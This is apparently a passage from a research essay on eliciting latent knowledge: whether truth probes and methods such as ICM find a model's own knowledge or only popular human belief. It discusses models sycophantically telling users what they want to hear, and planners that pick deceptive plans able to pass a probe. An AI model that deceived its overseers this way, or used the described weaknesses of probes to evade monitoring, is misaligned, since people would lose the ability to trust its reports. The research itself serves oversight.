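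The test fails if people are confidently wrong, as they are in the SmartVault, where a person who sees the diamond on the screen does not answer "I don't know". A related proposal for ELK was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations. Its answers are then varied and definite but no better informed. A linear probe could not learn to do this, but a simulated person with strong opinions would pass the test without doing this.

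Critics also doubt that the list would be short. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, argues that because language models are good at role-play, they could have hundreds of truth-like features, one for each of many ideologies. These features would overlap in complicated ways, and most of them may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues add that the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are all useful for predicting text on the internet.

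Burns's proposal depends on whether a model computes these beliefs all the time or only when the text calls for them. A model may be able to work out what an astrologer would say without doing so when asked for the capital of France. The proposal requires only that few such features are always present, so a model's ability to play many roles does not refute it.

The available counts do not settle this. Roger's 20 orthogonal probes could all have detected the same feature. *The Confidence Manifold* trained supervised probes in subspaces of increasing dimension and found that performance peaked at two to eight dimensions in all 11 models. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

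These small numbers seem to support Burns, but they measure how many dimensions are useful, not how many beliefs the model represents. The peak's location probably depends on the number of labels, because extra dimensions do less harm when there are more examples to learn from. The study also does not establish what each dimension represents. More importantly, features that agree on nearly all the test questions merge into one large eigenvalue, as truth and belief do in the blend. Counting them separately would require questions on which the simulated people disagree.

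### Whether there is one truth direction

So far we have assumed in the example that truth has a single direction. If it has several, a probe could identify the truth on easy questions and still fail on the hard ones that motivate ELK.

Whether a truth probe generalizes depends partly on the layer. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain facts, the reversal on negated facts disappeared in the middle layers, and by layer 25 there was some evidence of a shared direction. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness.

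Probes transferred poorly when the statements required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model represented the answer to some extent, but the direction learned from two-city statements did not capture it.

According to Poulis and colleagues, the 2025 version of *Truth-value judgment in language models*, by Schouten and co-authors, shows that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's output for that statement. This is reasonable if the premise is evidence, but it also raises the possibility that such probes measure whether a statement is true according to the preceding text, which may differ from whether it is actually true if that text is misleading.

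Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction for each benchmark by averaging the step from wrong answers to the right one over fifty questions. In an early version, they reported that the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal in most of the five models tested, and concluded that models have separate notions of correctness. In the current version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, they conclude more narrowly that the directions from knowledge benchmarks agree and only the TruthfulQA direction is nearly orthogonal to the rest.

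Sampling noise may explain part of the change, because fifty examples are few for estimating an average in 4,096 dimensions. By a rough calculation from the signal-to-noise ratio in the early version, two independent estimates of the same direction in Llama-3.1-8B would have a cosine of at most about 0.35. In the early results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction from science questions improved accuracy on biology by 20 points over the model's own output probabilities, even though the cosines were below 0.16, which suggests that the directions shared something.

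TruthfulQA is an informative exception because it consists of questions that people often get wrong. The running example can reproduce the result with one truth feature and one belief feature. On questions people get right, the average step from a false text to a true one is 4 along truth and 6 along belief. On common misconceptions, it is 4 along truth and −6 along belief. If people are wrong about 72% of the questions in a dataset, its average step is about (4, −2.7), which is nearly orthogonal to (4, 6). Near-orthogonality may therefore mean that ordinary benchmarks mix truth with popular belief, rather than that TruthfulQA has its own kind of truth. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, a probe fitted to ordinary benchmarks partly measures how popular a belief is.

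In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. How well a probe transferred to a new domain was almost a linear function of the similarity between probes (R² of at least 0.95), provided the similarity measure accounted for the covariance of the activations. Domain-specific directions worked better than general ones for changing a model's behaviour. One explanation they offer is that a general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

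They also found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of untruth in activation space. A direction learned from neutral facts may therefore be least reliable for detecting when a model tells users what they want to hear, which is one of the main failures ELK should catch.

Even an accurate probe may not detect knowledge that is unique to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard evaluations, classifiers that used the model's own activations did no better than classifiers that used another model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method could extract knowledge that only one model has.

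### Internal Coherence Maximization

Not every consistency method looks for a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels. A model sees all the examples but one, with their current labels, and assigns a probability to the label of the one left out. ICM looks for the labels that maximise

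α · (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of logical contradictions),

where α sets the balance. A contradiction might be two solutions to the same problem that have different answers but are both labelled "true". The search starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and repairs contradictions as it goes. It accepts every change that improves the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

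Models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on correct labels on TruthfulQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, and on GSM8K mathematics, with the 8B model. Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task that models do better than people, guessing an author's gender from a blog post. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. They then used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which rates an assistant's answers. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

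These results are much stronger than those of CCS, and two of them bear directly on human belief. On TruthfulQA, ICM could have converged on popular misconceptions but did not. On the blog posts, it was far more accurate than the annotators, so it cannot simply have copied their judgements. Still, people had already written down the answers to both tasks, in debunkings of myths and in authors' descriptions of themselves, so a model could have learned them from text.

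I think predictability only partly solves the problem of consistent rivals that Farquhar and colleagues identified, although Wen and colleagues say that it solves it. Predictability is a better guide than variance, because a random appended word is unlikely to fit a model's concept of truth. But it still favours whichever concept is easiest for the model to infer from examples. Suppose a model could predict each correct label with probability 0.95 and each popular answer with probability 0.97. Over 100 questions, the sum of log probabilities would be −5.1 for the correct labels and −3.0 for the popular answers, so ICM would choose the popular answers. A similar method that Canavan and colleagues tested came to label politically liberal answers as correct.

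Wen and colleagues demonstrate a related limit with an invented user who prefers poems that mention the sun. ICM predicted this user's preferences no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. They also found that removing the penalty for contradictions often left the best performance unchanged, although the search then collapsed more often into giving every example the same label. As with CCS, logical consistency was not the main reason the method succeeded.

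Another weakness of ICM for ELK is that it relies on the model's output probabilities. If a model followed a systematic rule for giving misleading answers, the misleading labels would be highly predictable from one another. Probes on activations at least do not depend on the outputs being truthful.

### What trusted labels can settle

A small set of reliable labels can remove many of these ambiguities. Suppose a method has produced K candidates, one of which is always right, and each wrong candidate gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of the labelled questions. A given wrong candidate matches all m randomly chosen labels with probability (1 − e)^m, so the probability that at least one wrong candidate does so is at most K(1 − e)^m. The table shows how many labels bring this bound below 5% for Burns's upper figure of 1,024 candidates.

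| Errors of each wrong candidate on labelled questions | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 5% | 194 |
| 1% | 988 |
| none | no number is enough |

A real truth probe makes some errors, so the actual numbers would be higher, but a few dozen labels should still be enough to fix the sign and reject directions that track an appended word or a political leaning, if these are unrelated to truth in the labelled data. Rejecting popular belief takes labelled questions that most people get wrong but the labeller gets right. Experts and people who have arranged a deception themselves, like the person who tampers with the camera, can supply some of these. These labels help to exclude the beliefs of people less informed than the labellers, but not the labellers' own beliefs.

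Ordinary labels can make the choice worse. In the running example, if people label a random sample and make their usual errors, the blend agrees with 99.9% of the labels and the truth coordinate with only 94.8%. Even after every question that people got wrong is removed, the blend still scores higher, at 100% compared with 99.8% for the truth coordinate. Farquhar and colleagues note the more basic difficulty that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

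Disagreement between candidates could still serve as a warning, even if nobody knows which candidate is right. In the example, a threshold on the size of the score along the disagreement direction could flag 99% of the questions on which truth and human belief differ, and only about 2% of the others. People could then examine the flagged questions more closely or refuse to act on them. But that direction is hard to find, because it has a small eigenvalue and is hardly better than chance on questions that people answer correctly.

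Without such a warning, the errors that matter would go unnoticed. The owner of the SmartVault would see a diamond on the screen, the probe would wrongly indicate that it was there, and their agreement would look like evidence that the probe worked. The errors would also become more common if a planner searched thousands of action sequences for one that passes the probe. The search would reward plans that deceive people, even if such plans were very rare among the examples used to test the probe.
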